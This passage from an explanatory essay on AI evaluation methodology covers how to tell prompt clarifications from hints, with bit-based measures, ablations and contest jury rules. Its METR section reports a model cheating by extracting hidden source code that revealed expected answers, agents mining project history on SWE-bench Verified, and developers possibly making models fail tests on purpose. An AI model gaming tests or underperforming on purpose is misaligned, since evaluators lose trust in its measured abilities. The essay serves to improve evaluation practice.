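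With enough outside help, even very long solutions are possible. In *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system that completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Fresh calls to a model decided each move by repeated voting, and software kept track of the disks. The model never had to do more than one step at a time, so the system's success is evidence about the model's ability to do single steps and about the software that joined them.

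Some newer models got further without such help. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, asked six models for complete lists of moves. At the fourth level of difficulty, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded and the other four collapsed. One of those four, GPT-5 Pro, was the strongest model on another puzzle in the study, which involved finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. How well a model lists Hanoi moves is evidently a poor guide to how well it solves other problems. These models are no longer the strongest, and the results don't indicate where current ones would fail.

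### Comparing the operations

These cases suggest that an evaluator can check a rewrite by listing the operations needed to solve the original task and the new version, then comparing the lists. If the new version no longer requires an operation that belongs to the tested skill, the rewrite has changed the test, even if the correct answers are the same.

| Rewrite | Work it removes | Work that remains |
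|---|---|---|
| Monsters become disks | Keeping awkward rules in mind | Planning the moves |
| Percentages become counts | Weighting by the base rate | Choosing the right group and dividing |
| Vowels become drinkers | Working out what would break the rule | Deciding whom to check |
| A list of moves becomes a program | Carrying out the moves | Producing the procedure and coding it |

The list should follow the easiest route to a correct answer, since a solver may take it. One way to find that route is to imagine someone who lacks the tested skill and ask whether they could pass anyway. Someone who always ignores base rates can pass the screening problem when it is stated in counts, but someone who can't plan will struggle with the Tower of Hanoi whether it has monsters or disks. In the leaf task, printing the constants would have let a programmer who knew no plant physiology pass.

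Rewording can also add operations to a task. Asking for all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, adds a lot of careful copying to a test of whether the solver understands the method. If copying isn't part of the tested skill, asking for a shorter answer improves the test, as long as that answer still requires the method.

The hardest operations to list are those that people perform without noticing. In Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that most of o4-mini's errors came from updating the board after it had chosen a correct move. With thirteen checkers of each colour, the board contains long runs of the same letter, and o4-mini would drop an R from a run that should have grown by one. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers (R1, R2 and so on) or the squares, though they haven't tested either. Numbering keeps the moves,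 strategy and goal the same, so a person would probably say that nothing had changed, but it might remove the operation that made these models fail. An evaluator would only know to list that operation after reading the models' wrong answers.

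## Experiments that separate better understanding from help

If numbering the checkers helps models with Checker Jumping, evaluators can't tell why from the size of the improvement. A sentence that only corrects a misreading can raise a score much more than one that gives away a method. To find the cause, evaluators have to vary the wording in ways that would affect a solver that misunderstands the task differently from one that lacks the skill to solve it.

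### The value of a hint in bits

Let p0 be a solver's success rate without an addition, and p1 its success rate with it. The addition's value in bits is

value = log₂(p1 / p0)

so each bit doubles the success rate. An addition that raises the rate from 1/32 to 1/4 is worth three bits. A solver that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so three bits reduce the expected number from 32 to 4, a factor of eight.

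If a solver picks at random among eight methods, only one of which works, and carries that one out correctly a quarter of the time, a hint naming the right method raises its success rate from 1/32 to 1/4, a gain of three bits. A pure clarification produces the same gain if the task description has eight equally plausible readings and the solver succeeds at the intended one a quarter of the time.

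Bits are still more useful than percentage points for comparing additions. Suppose a solver understands a task half of the time, solves it 40% of the time when it does, and never passes otherwise, so its success rate is 20%. A clarification that prevents the misreading would double that rate, and so would a method hint that raises the 40% to 80%. Each adds one bit. In percentage points, however, the second addition looks twice as valuable in either order, because the first raises the score from 20% to 40% and the second raises it from 40% to 80%.

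*HintEval* (2025), which presents software for writing and judging hints, reports a test in which people correctly answered 89 of 500 questions unaided, then another 312 after seeing hints for the rest. The researchers had already removed the hints most likely to leak the answer. Overall success rose from 17.8% to 80.2%, or about 2.2 bits, though some of the gain may come from having a second try.

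The measure works badly when p0 is close to zero. A solver that fails 20 unaided runs might have a true success rate of 1%, or of 10%. If it succeeds half the time with the hint, the hint would be worth 5.6 bits in the first case and 2.3 bits in the second.

### Usable information

In classical information theory, most hints add no information, because a well-specified puzzle already implies its answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on what the solver can compute. Its example is an intercepted message in code. The message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does for someone with unlimited computing power, but almost none for anyone else, so decrypting it creates usable information for them.

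To measure this, they start with V, the set of prediction rules available to the solver. A rule's surprise at an answer is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. H(Y) is the lowest average surprise at the right answer Y that any rule in V can achieve unaided, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with some extra material X. The usable information in X is the difference:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

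*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which compares the probability of the right answer with and without X. It has the same form as log₂(p1/p0), but uses probabilities instead of success rates, and it can be negative. Usable information can't be negative on average, because Xu and colleagues assume a solver can ignore X. Language models can't always ignore what is in their prompts, so a hint's average value can be negative for them.

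Usable information explains why repeating a rule the solver overlooked can help, but it doesn't show whether an addition clarified the task. That depends on what the test measures. Decrypting an enemy message for the solver is a clarification if the test measures how well the solver judges the enemy's plans, but it solves the whole task if the test measures codebreaking.

Elizabeth Donoway and several groups of colleagues have studied the similar question of when fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) elicits an ability the model already had and when it teaches a new one. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. *Bits That Count*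 reports that teaching an ability takes orders of magnitude more information than eliciting one.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single example can make such a difference. If a model is choosing among m possible rules and an example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of reply is wanted without teaching any arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a sentence that picks out one of 1,024 equally likely readings would provide ten bits of information, even though it only clarifies the task.

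An addition to a prompt can elicit an ability the model already has and still be scaffolding. A model told to use induction can usually do induction already, but the hint means it doesn't have to choose the method itself.

### The misreading ceiling

Transcripts make a more direct test possible. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on one item and sorts the runs:

- 25 misread the task
- 40 understood it and solved it
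- 35 understood it and failed

Of the 75 runs in which the task was understood, 40 succeeded. If the other 25 would have succeeded at the same rate with the task understood, perfect clarification should raise the overall success rate from 40% to 40/75, or about 53%.

Now suppose the rewritten item scores 72%. Fixing misreadings can't account for the whole gain, because the score would be only 65% even if all 25 misread runs had succeeded. The model must also be doing better in runs where it used to understand the task and fail. In terms of the card puzzle, clarification raises a from 75% to 100% and leaves s at 53%, but a score of 72% requires s to have risen too.

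The calculation depends on the evaluator sorting the runs correctly. If ten of the 35 failures were actually subtle misreadings, the expected score would be 40/65, or 62%, and the maximum would be 75%, so the result would be surprising but not impossible.

Clarification can also raise s without helping with the solution. A model that uses half of its tokens to work out the rules has more left for the problem once the rules are clear. The evaluator can check for this by giving the model a larger token budget on the original version.

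Chance could also produce a gap between versions. With 100 runs of each version, the gap between 53% and 72% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. With 20 runs of each, it would be only slightly more than one standard error.

The most serious mistake is to pool different items. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, May 2026) shows how far this can distort the ceiling. It used 51 tasks in which an agent builds a model to predict one column of a data table. It gave that column a neutral name, such as "val_1", added a decoy, "val_2", with the same values in a different order, and edited the instructions so that nothing indicated which column to predict. In a third condition, the agent could ask one question before modelling, and another language model would name the right column if asked but give no modelling advice.

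| Agent | Clear task | Ambiguous task | Ambiguous, one question allowed | Ambiguous, only runs that chose the right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The ceiling method, if applied to the pooled tasks, would use the last column to predict how well each agent does when the task is clear. On a scale from 0 to 1, it predicts 0.85 for GPT-5.4, but the true figure is 0.61. Stoisser and colleagues explain that the prediction is too high because the runs that chose the right column came disproportionately from easier tasks. An evaluator who trusted the 0.85 could add a method hint, see the score rise from 0.32 to 0.80, and wrongly conclude that clarification explained the whole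 gain. Evaluators should therefore calculate the ceiling separately for each item, which takes many runs per item.

The study provides good evidence that clarification alone can raise scores a lot. When Gemini 3 Flash could ask its question, it chose the right column in 96% of runs instead of 43%, and it scored almost as well as on the clear tasks. The answer named a column and gave no help with modelling. A competent solver probably couldn't have worked out the column unaided, since none of the statistical methods or language models the researchers tried did reliably better than guessing at identifying it.

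In a second set of 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed the scoring rule instead. One task is to find cacti in aerial photographs, and the original instructions name a measure that rewards ranking the photographs by probability. Without that sentence, the instructions don't specify whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. The five agents' average scores, which started between 0.11 and 0.31, fell by between 0.04 and 0.09.

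### Asking the solver to restate the task

An evaluator can check how a solver understands a task by asking it to restate the task. If a new wording improves results by clarifying the task, the solver's restatements should often be wrong under the old wording and right under the new one. Runs with correct restatements should also succeed equally often under both wordings. If they succeed more often under the new wording, that wording has probably helped with the solution as well.

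Restating a task can reveal surprising misreadings. In one of the ambiguous data tasks, about bicycle hire, Gemini 3 Flash interpreted "val_1" and "val_2" as the rentals by casual and registered users, added them together and predicted the total. The submission had the right format, so from the score alone the failure would have looked like poor modelling.

However, a solver can copy the instructions accurately without understanding them, so asking about a borderline case is safer. In the card puzzle, for example, the evaluator could ask whether 378 | 12456 counts as a correct answer. A solver that says yes hasn't understood that the hands must be equal in size, even if it can recite the rule.

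A solver can give a confident final answer even when it has noticed that the task is ambiguous, so reading the answer is no substitute for asking the solver. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of the audited column-task runs, but its final answers never mentioned that the user might want to change the choice it had made.

Writing the restatement may also improve the solver's performance. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the whole prompt twice. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened none. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

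Repeating a prompt can raise a language model's scores even though it adds no information. When a list of names comes before the question, the model first reads the list without knowing what it will be asked. When the list appears again, the model can process it with the question in mind. That seems to help it find the name, not to correct a misunderstanding of the question.

The effect nearly disappeared when models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that such models often begin by repeating the question anyway. For models that answer directly, the evaluator should collect restatements in runs separate from the scored ones.

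### Adding irrelevant text

Any addition to a prompt makes it longer, and length alone could change the score. Leviathan and colleagues tested this by padding the prompt with full stops until it was as long as a version that repeated the prompt. The padding didn't help, so the content of the repetition must have mattered.

Padding used to be a fairly safe control. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests when meaningless filler preceded their answers. Some later models do benefit from filler. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems without writing any reasoning, adding a count from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised its score from 45% to 51%. For such models, part of the gain from a long explanation may come from the extra computation its length allows.

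If padding the prompt with irrelevant text helps as much as the new wording, neither clarification nor a hint explains the gain. Both explanations remain possible if padding has no effect, because clarifications and hints both add content that padding lacks. Padding can also distract a model and lower its score, which makes the new wording look better by comparison. The evaluator therefore needs scores for the original prompt, the padded prompt and the new wording.

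A partial reminder is another useful control. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the words that a model found hardest to predict from their context, and kept most of the benefit of repeating everything across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. If repeating an existing rule helps as much as explaining it in new words, the rule was probably clear enough and the model was failing to use it.

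### Removing one cue at a time

A rewrite usually changes several things at once, so evaluators can remove the new sentences one by one. The kind of failure is often more informative than the size of the drop in score. If removing a sentence makes the solver answer a different question well, as when a card player makes hands of three and five, the sentence was clarifying the task. If the solver still attempts the right task but gets stuck, the sentence was probably helping to solve it.

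Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated this kind of deletion. A language model divided each task description into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. It estimated how much each piece mattered and whether an agent could guess it, then deleted one or two. The researchers ran agents on the results and kept 285 altered descriptions from three benchmarks. In a further condition, agents could question a simulated user, who would answer only about the missing pieces. These are average shares of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts:

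| Benchmark | Original | With deletions | With deletions and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of these drops is a poor measure of how unclear ordinary instructions are, because Pu and colleagues selected tasks that models could do and chose a fixed mix of harmful and harmless deletions. In the MCP-Atlas set, for example, half of the altered descriptions were ones that agents had consistently failed on.

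The drops also reflect both lost clarity and lost help. One office task asks for spreadsheet headings in sky blue, "#87CEEB". Nobody could work out that exact code if it were deleted, and knowing it doesn't make the formatting easier, so the deletion only makes the target unclear. But the researchers' list of removable details also includes the method to use and how to operate particular tools. An agent that fails without those may still have understood the request. Letting the agent ask questions doesn't separate the two effects, because the simulated user can restore a deleted method as readily as a deleted colour.

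Deleting a detail from a request sometimes produces a different task that is still clear. Removing "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users leaves a request to find all users. An agent that answers it correctly fails the original test without having misunderstood the request. Pu and colleagues screened for such cases by checking whether every attempt reached the same answer and whether that answer satisfied the shortened request. They found 18 such cases among 233 candidates for the office tasks.

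Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can do more harm than deleting it. On those 233 candidates, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% when details were deleted but on only 19.2% when they were replaced with phrases such as "the file". The researchers suggest that an agent is more likely to notice a visible gap, whereas it tends to guess the missing detail when given a vague phrase. An evaluator who tests a sentence by making it vaguer may therefore overestimate how much the sentence contributed.

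Single deletions can also miss cues that duplicate each other. If two sentences each state the four-card rule, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. The evaluator has to remove both to see that the rule matters. With two additions, that requires testing all four combinations, as in the example where each addition was worth one bit. The coding ablations removed SWE-bench Pro's requirements as a block, so they could not separate the effects of individual requirements.

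### Trying the wording on new tasks

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks under any of ten wordings. The best of the ten will score about 61% on average, but its score on 50 new tasks should fall back to about 50%.

New tasks also reveal advice that suits only the old ones. For example, a harness that was decisive in one ARC-AGI-3 game was no use in another. But a gain that carries over isn't necessarily due to clarification, because advice such as "Put every block on the table first" works for any arrangement of blocks. And some clarifications don't carry over, such as the definition of a flag used in only one programming task.

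The best new tasks are those where the two explanations predict different results. For the block problem, the evaluator could require the shortest plan and choose starting positions where following the table-first advice wastes moves. Stating the rule that only a clear block may move would still help anyone who had misunderstood it, but the advice would now hurt. If a rewrite containing both helps on the original tasks but hurts on these, the advice was probably responsible for much of the original gain.

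### Giving people and models the same instructions

Evaluators can check whether a task description is unclear by comparing how much an addition to it helps human experts and novices. Experts already know the methods, so a method hint should do little for them, but a clarification helps them if the original wording misled them. Novices may gain from both. An addition that helps experts is therefore likely to be a clarification, while one that helps only novices is more likely to be scaffolding. This comparison fails if the experts already score close to 100%, or if they share a convention that tells them what an unclear sentence means.

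People and models need matching instructions before their results can be compared. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a finding that language models handle nested grammar less reliably than people. The sentences resembled "The dogs that the boy near the cars sees are barking", where "sees" has to agree with "boy" even though "cars" is closer. The earlier study had given instructions and training to the people but not to the models.

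Lampinen gave large models a short prompt that contained much less than the training people had received. The models then outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people might at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

The models' original failures were therefore poor evidence that they couldn't handle the grammar. But the improvement doesn't show that they had only misunderstood what to do, because examples, like the training that people received, can teach as well as clarify. To separate clarifying from teaching, an evaluator could give both models and people examples with simple grammar, which show what kind of answer to give without demonstrating how to handle nesting.

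People and models can be given the same text and still be tested under different conditions. For example, a person may see a grid game as a picture while a model gets it as numbers. An evaluator should match not only the text but also what people and models see and remember, and how much practice they get.

### Counting hints

Educational psychologists have long used hints to measure ability. In the 1980s, Ann Brown, Joseph Campione and their colleagues developed graduated prompting, in which a child who can't solve a problem receives a fixed series of hints, from general to explicit. The last hints practically give the solution. The child's score is the number of hints needed, so lower is better. The testers then give the child new problems to see how much help the child still needs. The researchers found that these scores helped predict how much children would improve, beyond what ordinary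 ability tests predicted.

Researchers have used similar procedures with questions for adults and with language models. In *WikiHint* (2024), people first tried each question without hints, then read hints until they could answer it. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), a tutor model gave a student model up to five hints on each mathematics problem and stopped when the student got the right answer. In most languages the student needed about two hints on average, but in Telugu the hints didn't help.

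When an evaluator keeps giving hints until the solver gets a right answer, the solver also gets extra attempts. A solver that succeeds on 30% of attempts without hints would get at least one right answer in five attempts 83% of the time, even if every hint were useless. The evaluator should also measure how much the solver improves with the same number of attempts and no hints.

Graduated prompting can keep clarifications separate from help if the evaluator gives the clarifications first and counts only the hints that follow. In the block problem, the evaluator could begin by giving the solver the notation, the rule about clear blocks and the exact goal. "Put every block on the table first" would then count as the first hint, and "Start by moving C" as the second.

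Some hints help more than others, so the evaluator can also record the success rate at each stage. If it rises from 5% to 10% with the clarifications, to 40% with the method and to 80% with the first move, those additions are worth one, two and one bits, counting each doubling as one bit. The order affects these values, because a hint is worth less if an earlier one contained the same information. An evaluator can measure this effect by starting a fresh copy of the model for each combination of hints. Brown and Campione couldn't do this with children, because a child who has heard the first move can't go back to the problem without knowing it.

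## Rules evaluators use to decide what may be added

Testing every combination of hints takes many runs, and evaluators often have to decide what to add to a task before they can do those runs. Deciding after seeing the scores is also risky, because almost any sentence that helped can then be called a clarification. Evaluators and exam juries have therefore written rules for what may be added.

### METR's categories of failure

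METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published a set of guidelines in March 2024. Evaluators first improve a model's training, prompts and tools on a practice set of tasks. They then run it on a separate test set and read the transcripts of its failures, which they sort into three groups:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Evaluators correct it even during the final test, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching over the mistake, or counting the run as a success.
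- A real failure has no obvious fix. Evaluators may work on it with the practice tasks but must leave it alone in the final test.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand that could do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but telling it to check less could spoil its next task. Evaluators may patch tradeoffs in the final test, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

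METR counts ambiguous instructions as a task bug if the agent interprets them reasonably and scores badly as a result. It always treats bugs as spurious failures, along with cases where the people who tried a task relied on information that the agent could not get.

Failures caused by missing knowledge are harder to classify. METR calls such a failure spurious if evaluators could have prevented it by adding the same text to every task's prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools. It calls the failure real if the model lacked a fact, hint or piece of advice specific to particular tasks. The reasoning seems to be that text included with every task can't have been tailored to one problem.

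For bad habits, such as stopping halfway or waiting for permission, METR also requires that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject and no special knowledge of the task be able to notice and correct the mistake. Such a person could tell an agent that it had left the job unfinished, but not that induction would work. This limits how much of the solution a correction can contain.

METR also suggests looking at tasks where an agent's scores vary widely. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 could mean that the task has two plausible readings, although crashes or lucky guesses could produce the same pattern.

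METR described all this as reasoned guesses. It hadn't yet run a full evaluation under the guidelines or tested whether the three groups behave as described.

### What METR does now

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model would complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff still adjust the harness for spurious failures on a small practice set before running the test set. They also repair the tasks themselves. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53 others, giving 40 of those a new definition. It usually did so because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error, or the task was easy to cheat on. Unlike patching a single model's run, repairing a task helps every model that attempts it later.

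METR's 2024 guidelines recommended correcting spurious failures before publishing a score, but METR doesn't always do this. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it read many failed runs and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed abilities that its agent's software lacked. It still included those tasks in the headline time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and reported separately that leaving out seven of them would raise the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

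There was good reason to keep the figures separate, because reading only failed runs biases the correction upwards. Suppose a model passes 50 of 80 clear tasks and, by guessing the intended meaning, 10 of 20 ambiguous ones. Its score is 60%. An evaluator who reads only the failures will find and remove the 10 ambiguous tasks that the model guessed wrong, which raises the score to 60 out of 90, or 67%. Removing all 20 ambiguous tasks would give 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

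A few ambiguous tasks matter more as models improve. METR (2026) points out that if 2% of tasks were broken or unfair, scores could level off at 98%, and every model's time horizon at 99% reliability would appear to be zero.

METR has also had the opposite problem with newer models, which sometimes succeed in ways that perhaps shouldn't count. It considers a model to be cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if its cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any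 of these measurements robust.

METR believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Evaluators might therefore consider adding a clarification such as "Do not look for the hidden tests", which states a rule without helping the model solve the task. Adding it could well lower the model's score.

### Deciding what the evaluator intended

A rule against disallowed strategies is hard to apply when the task description doesn't mention the strategy. In late 2025, NIST, the US government's standards agency, said that judging whether a test measures what it should depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke a stated rule or should have understood an unstated one. For example, some agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched the project's history and found information about later versions of the code. That isn't evidence of skill at fixing bugs,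 even if nobody had told them not to look. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

The same standard applies to additions, but it only works if the evaluator has defined the task's intent in enough detail beforehand. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, shows why with a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the user.

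If the test was meant to measure whether the agent applies a policy as the company means it, the failing grade was right, and a sentence closing the loophole would be a clarification. If it was meant to measure whether the agent can find the best outcome the written policy allows, the grade was wrong, and closing the loophole would remove what the model had done well.

In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, which advises people who write agent tasks, Bercovich distinguishes a prompt, which is meant to help an agent succeed, from a benchmark, which is meant to test whether it can. An author who forgets the difference will keep adding whatever makes the agent pass. Bercovich recommends writing the instructions as one would for a strong engineer.

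Terminal-Bench asks contributors to its newest version to check their idea against a rubric and get a maintainer's approval before they build the task. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 3.0*, a post on Turing's company blog, describes the instruction as what a competent practitioner would be told, and the checker as one that passes an answer if and only if it completes the instruction. The requirement on the checker works well for finding missing information, because if a program does everything the instruction requires and still fails, either the instruction or the checker needs repair. Only the comparison with a competent practitioner guards against too much information, since an instruction that included the whole solution would still satisfy the requirement on the checker.

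Sometimes completing the description seems to require giving the answer. Commelin and Massot (2019) ran into this in a discussion among users of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The first problem of the 2019 Mathematical Olympiad asks for every function f from integers to integers such that, for all a and b,

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

The solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + c for any integer c. If a formal version of the problem leaves the solution set blank, the solver can fill in "all functions that satisfy the equation", which is true and takes no work to prove. Commelin thought this showed the problem was badly specified, and noted that exam students in Germany try the same trick. But Massot pointed out that even this easy problem becomes much easier if the statement includes the solutions. Asking for an explicit formula would rule out the trick without giving away the solutions.

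### Contest juries

Exam juries have to decide within minutes, while the contestant waits. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025) allow contestants to submit written questions during the first half hour, and a jury of the national team leaders and a chair decides on the replies. The jury also approves every translation before the exam. Without that step, a leader could make a problem easier for one team while translating it.

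The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, restricts the form of the replies. Older IOI advice to contestants allowed only "Yes", "No" and "No comment". The IOI's 2025 contest rules add a reply for questions that don't have a yes-or-no answer, and let the committee elaborate if it thinks that necessary. As a general rule, the committee answers "Yes" or "No" only if the relevant part of the task statement is wrong, ambiguous or potentially confusing. It commonly declines to comment in these situations:

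- The answer follows from the task statement, directly or indirectly.
- Finding the answer is part of the contestant's task.
- The statement deliberately leaves the point open, so the contestant shouldn't assume either answer. If a statement mentions a sequence, for example, the program may have to handle repeated elements.

In the card puzzle, "Is it true that each hand must have four cards?" would get a "Yes" because the original statement left this open, but "Is it true that pairing the cards helps?" would get no comment.

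The format limits how much a reply can reveal. A contestant has to think of a possibility before asking about it, and a plain yes or no then provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. Using the same refusal for all three situations also limits what contestants can learn. If the committee had a special reply for "that is part of your task", contestants could find out which ideas mattered by asking about them one by one.

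The International Linguistics Olympiad has a different rule, perhaps because its problems are about words. Under its rules approved in July 2026, a contestant may ask what an unfamiliar word means, but the jury will refuse to explain it if that would give the contestant an unfair advantage. The jury normally won't translate the word into another language either. An advantage here is relative to the other contestants, so explaining a word can restore equality if everyone else already knows it, but can create an advantage if working out such meanings is part of the problem.

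### Five additions under the rules

The table applies these rules to five additions from earlier cases. The third column covers the uniqueness rule, which allows only additions that settle the target.

| Addition | Could the same text or setting go with every task? | Does it settle which answers pass? | Informatics committee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function name that the tests require | No | Yes | Supplies it in advance | Add it |
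| The family of the leaf model | No | Yes, with that checker | Answers only if the statement is ambiguous | Add it if experts couldn't have identified the family |
| "Use induction" | Not if someone picks it for one problem | No | No comment | Leave it out if choosing a method is part of the test |
| "Put every block on the table first" | Yes, if every task is a block problem | No | No comment | Leave it out if the test is of planning |
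| Reasoning preserved between moves | Yes | No | Has no rule for this | Allow it unless the test includes keeping one's own notes |

The function name fails METR's test for missing knowledge because it is useless in any other task. METR would still correct the failure, since choosing a different sensible name is a reasonable way to interpret an incomplete description. Evaluators using the define-and-use rule reach the same result by comparing the code with the tests. The question doesn't arise in the informatics contest because contestants receive files that specify the interface, along with an example program that shows how to use it without solving the problem.

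For the leaf model, the verdict depends on whether a good physiologist could have recognised the right family. If a good physiologist couldn't have, the failure was a task bug, and the committee would answer a question about it. If one could have, METR would call it a real failure caused by a lack of expertise in a technical subject. The committee would then decline to comment, because identifying the family would be the contestant's job. The uniqueness rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

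Huang and Yang defended "use induction" as general advice. The wording is general, but they attached it to Problem 1 and gave Problem 2 different advice. Printing the right method above each problem would tell a contestant which one to choose, which they couldn't learn from the same list of common methods printed above every problem.

The table-first advice needs no such selection. In a benchmark consisting only of block problems, an evaluator could print it above every task without reading any of them, and it would still supply much of the plan. The one-text test alone would miss this problem, but METR's definition of a spurious failure guards against it by requiring a fix to work on almost any set of tasks, and advice about blocks doesn't help with debugging a website.

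Rules about wording hardly apply to preserved reasoning because it is a setting rather than text in the prompt. METR's guidelines support its use, since under them evaluators should use the best tools available, including some way to manage long tasks within a limited context. ARC Prize tests people and models by the same procedure, but this doesn't settle what memory a model should have, so it publishes scores with and without preserved reasoning.

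### When general advice does tested work

The examples of the function name and the table-first advice show that an addition can be general but unfair, or specific but fair. METR's guidelines include a subtler case, a spurious failure in which an agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of tokens left. The suggested fixes include reminding the agent to check carefully, which would suit any benchmark task. But an agent that works alone has to know when to check its work. If the score is supposed to show how reliable the agent is without supervision, the reminder supplies part of the ability being tested.

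A prompt used for every task can still contain hints for specific tasks. An evaluator with 200 tasks could write one long prompt that includes "If the problem is about sunny lines, use induction" and 199 similar sentences, then put it above every task. METR's wording excludes this because it refers to a small number of facts that apply generally, but evaluators could disagree about what counts as small.

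Separating practice tasks from test tasks is a firmer protection. If evaluators finish the added text before they read the test tasks, they can't fit it to particular ones. But this doesn't protect a benchmark whose tasks are all alike, such as a set of block problems.

### Different purposes permit different help

Under METR's 2024 guidelines for assessing risk, the score is supposed to represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. METR gives three reasons for this. First, somebody might steal the model or train it further. Second, users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and some may find better ones than the evaluator did. Third, the developer might have altered the model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the abilities they measure.

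In safety testing, underestimating a model's capabilities is the more dangerous mistake, so METR permits extra training, the best available harness and patches for spurious failures. Because a developer may want its model to look harmless, METR also treats it as a warning sign if decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat significantly lower the score. A company advertising the same model would be tempted to raise the score instead.

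METR doesn't let evaluators fix real failures in the final test by adding advice about individual problems. Whether a risk assessment should ever include such advice depends on who would use the model. A chemist could name a promising method for a model to try, but a novice probably couldn't, so an evaluator worried about novices should leave the method out.

Evaluators who only want to rank models can give a lot of help or very little, as long as every model gets the same help. Ambiguous tasks may also distort rankings less than absolute scores. When METR left out the seven problematic tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the earlier GPT-5 both rose by about 28%. The tasks had made both models look weaker without changing how they compared.

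To compare models with people, evaluators need to give both the same help. METR generally gives its human experts the same instructions as the agents. Suppose an expert needs four hours for a task, or one hour with a hint. An agent that solves it with the hint gets credit for a four-hour task if the expert worked without the hint, but only a one-hour task if the expert had it too. The same applies to tools. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objects that xAI, the company behind Grok 4, shouldn't have reported scores with a Python tool on two mathematics contests that people are meant to do by hand.

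Claims that a system did something independently permit the least help. In July 2025, around the time OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao published a post about how much such a result depends on the conditions. Tao notes that contestants may ask about the wording of a problem, so ordinary clarification is already part of the exam. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the whole post, in which he imagines seven changes to the format:

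- The students get several days for each problem.
- The team leader rewrites the questions in a form that the students find easier.
- The students can use calculators, textbooks, proof software and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their progress.
- The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
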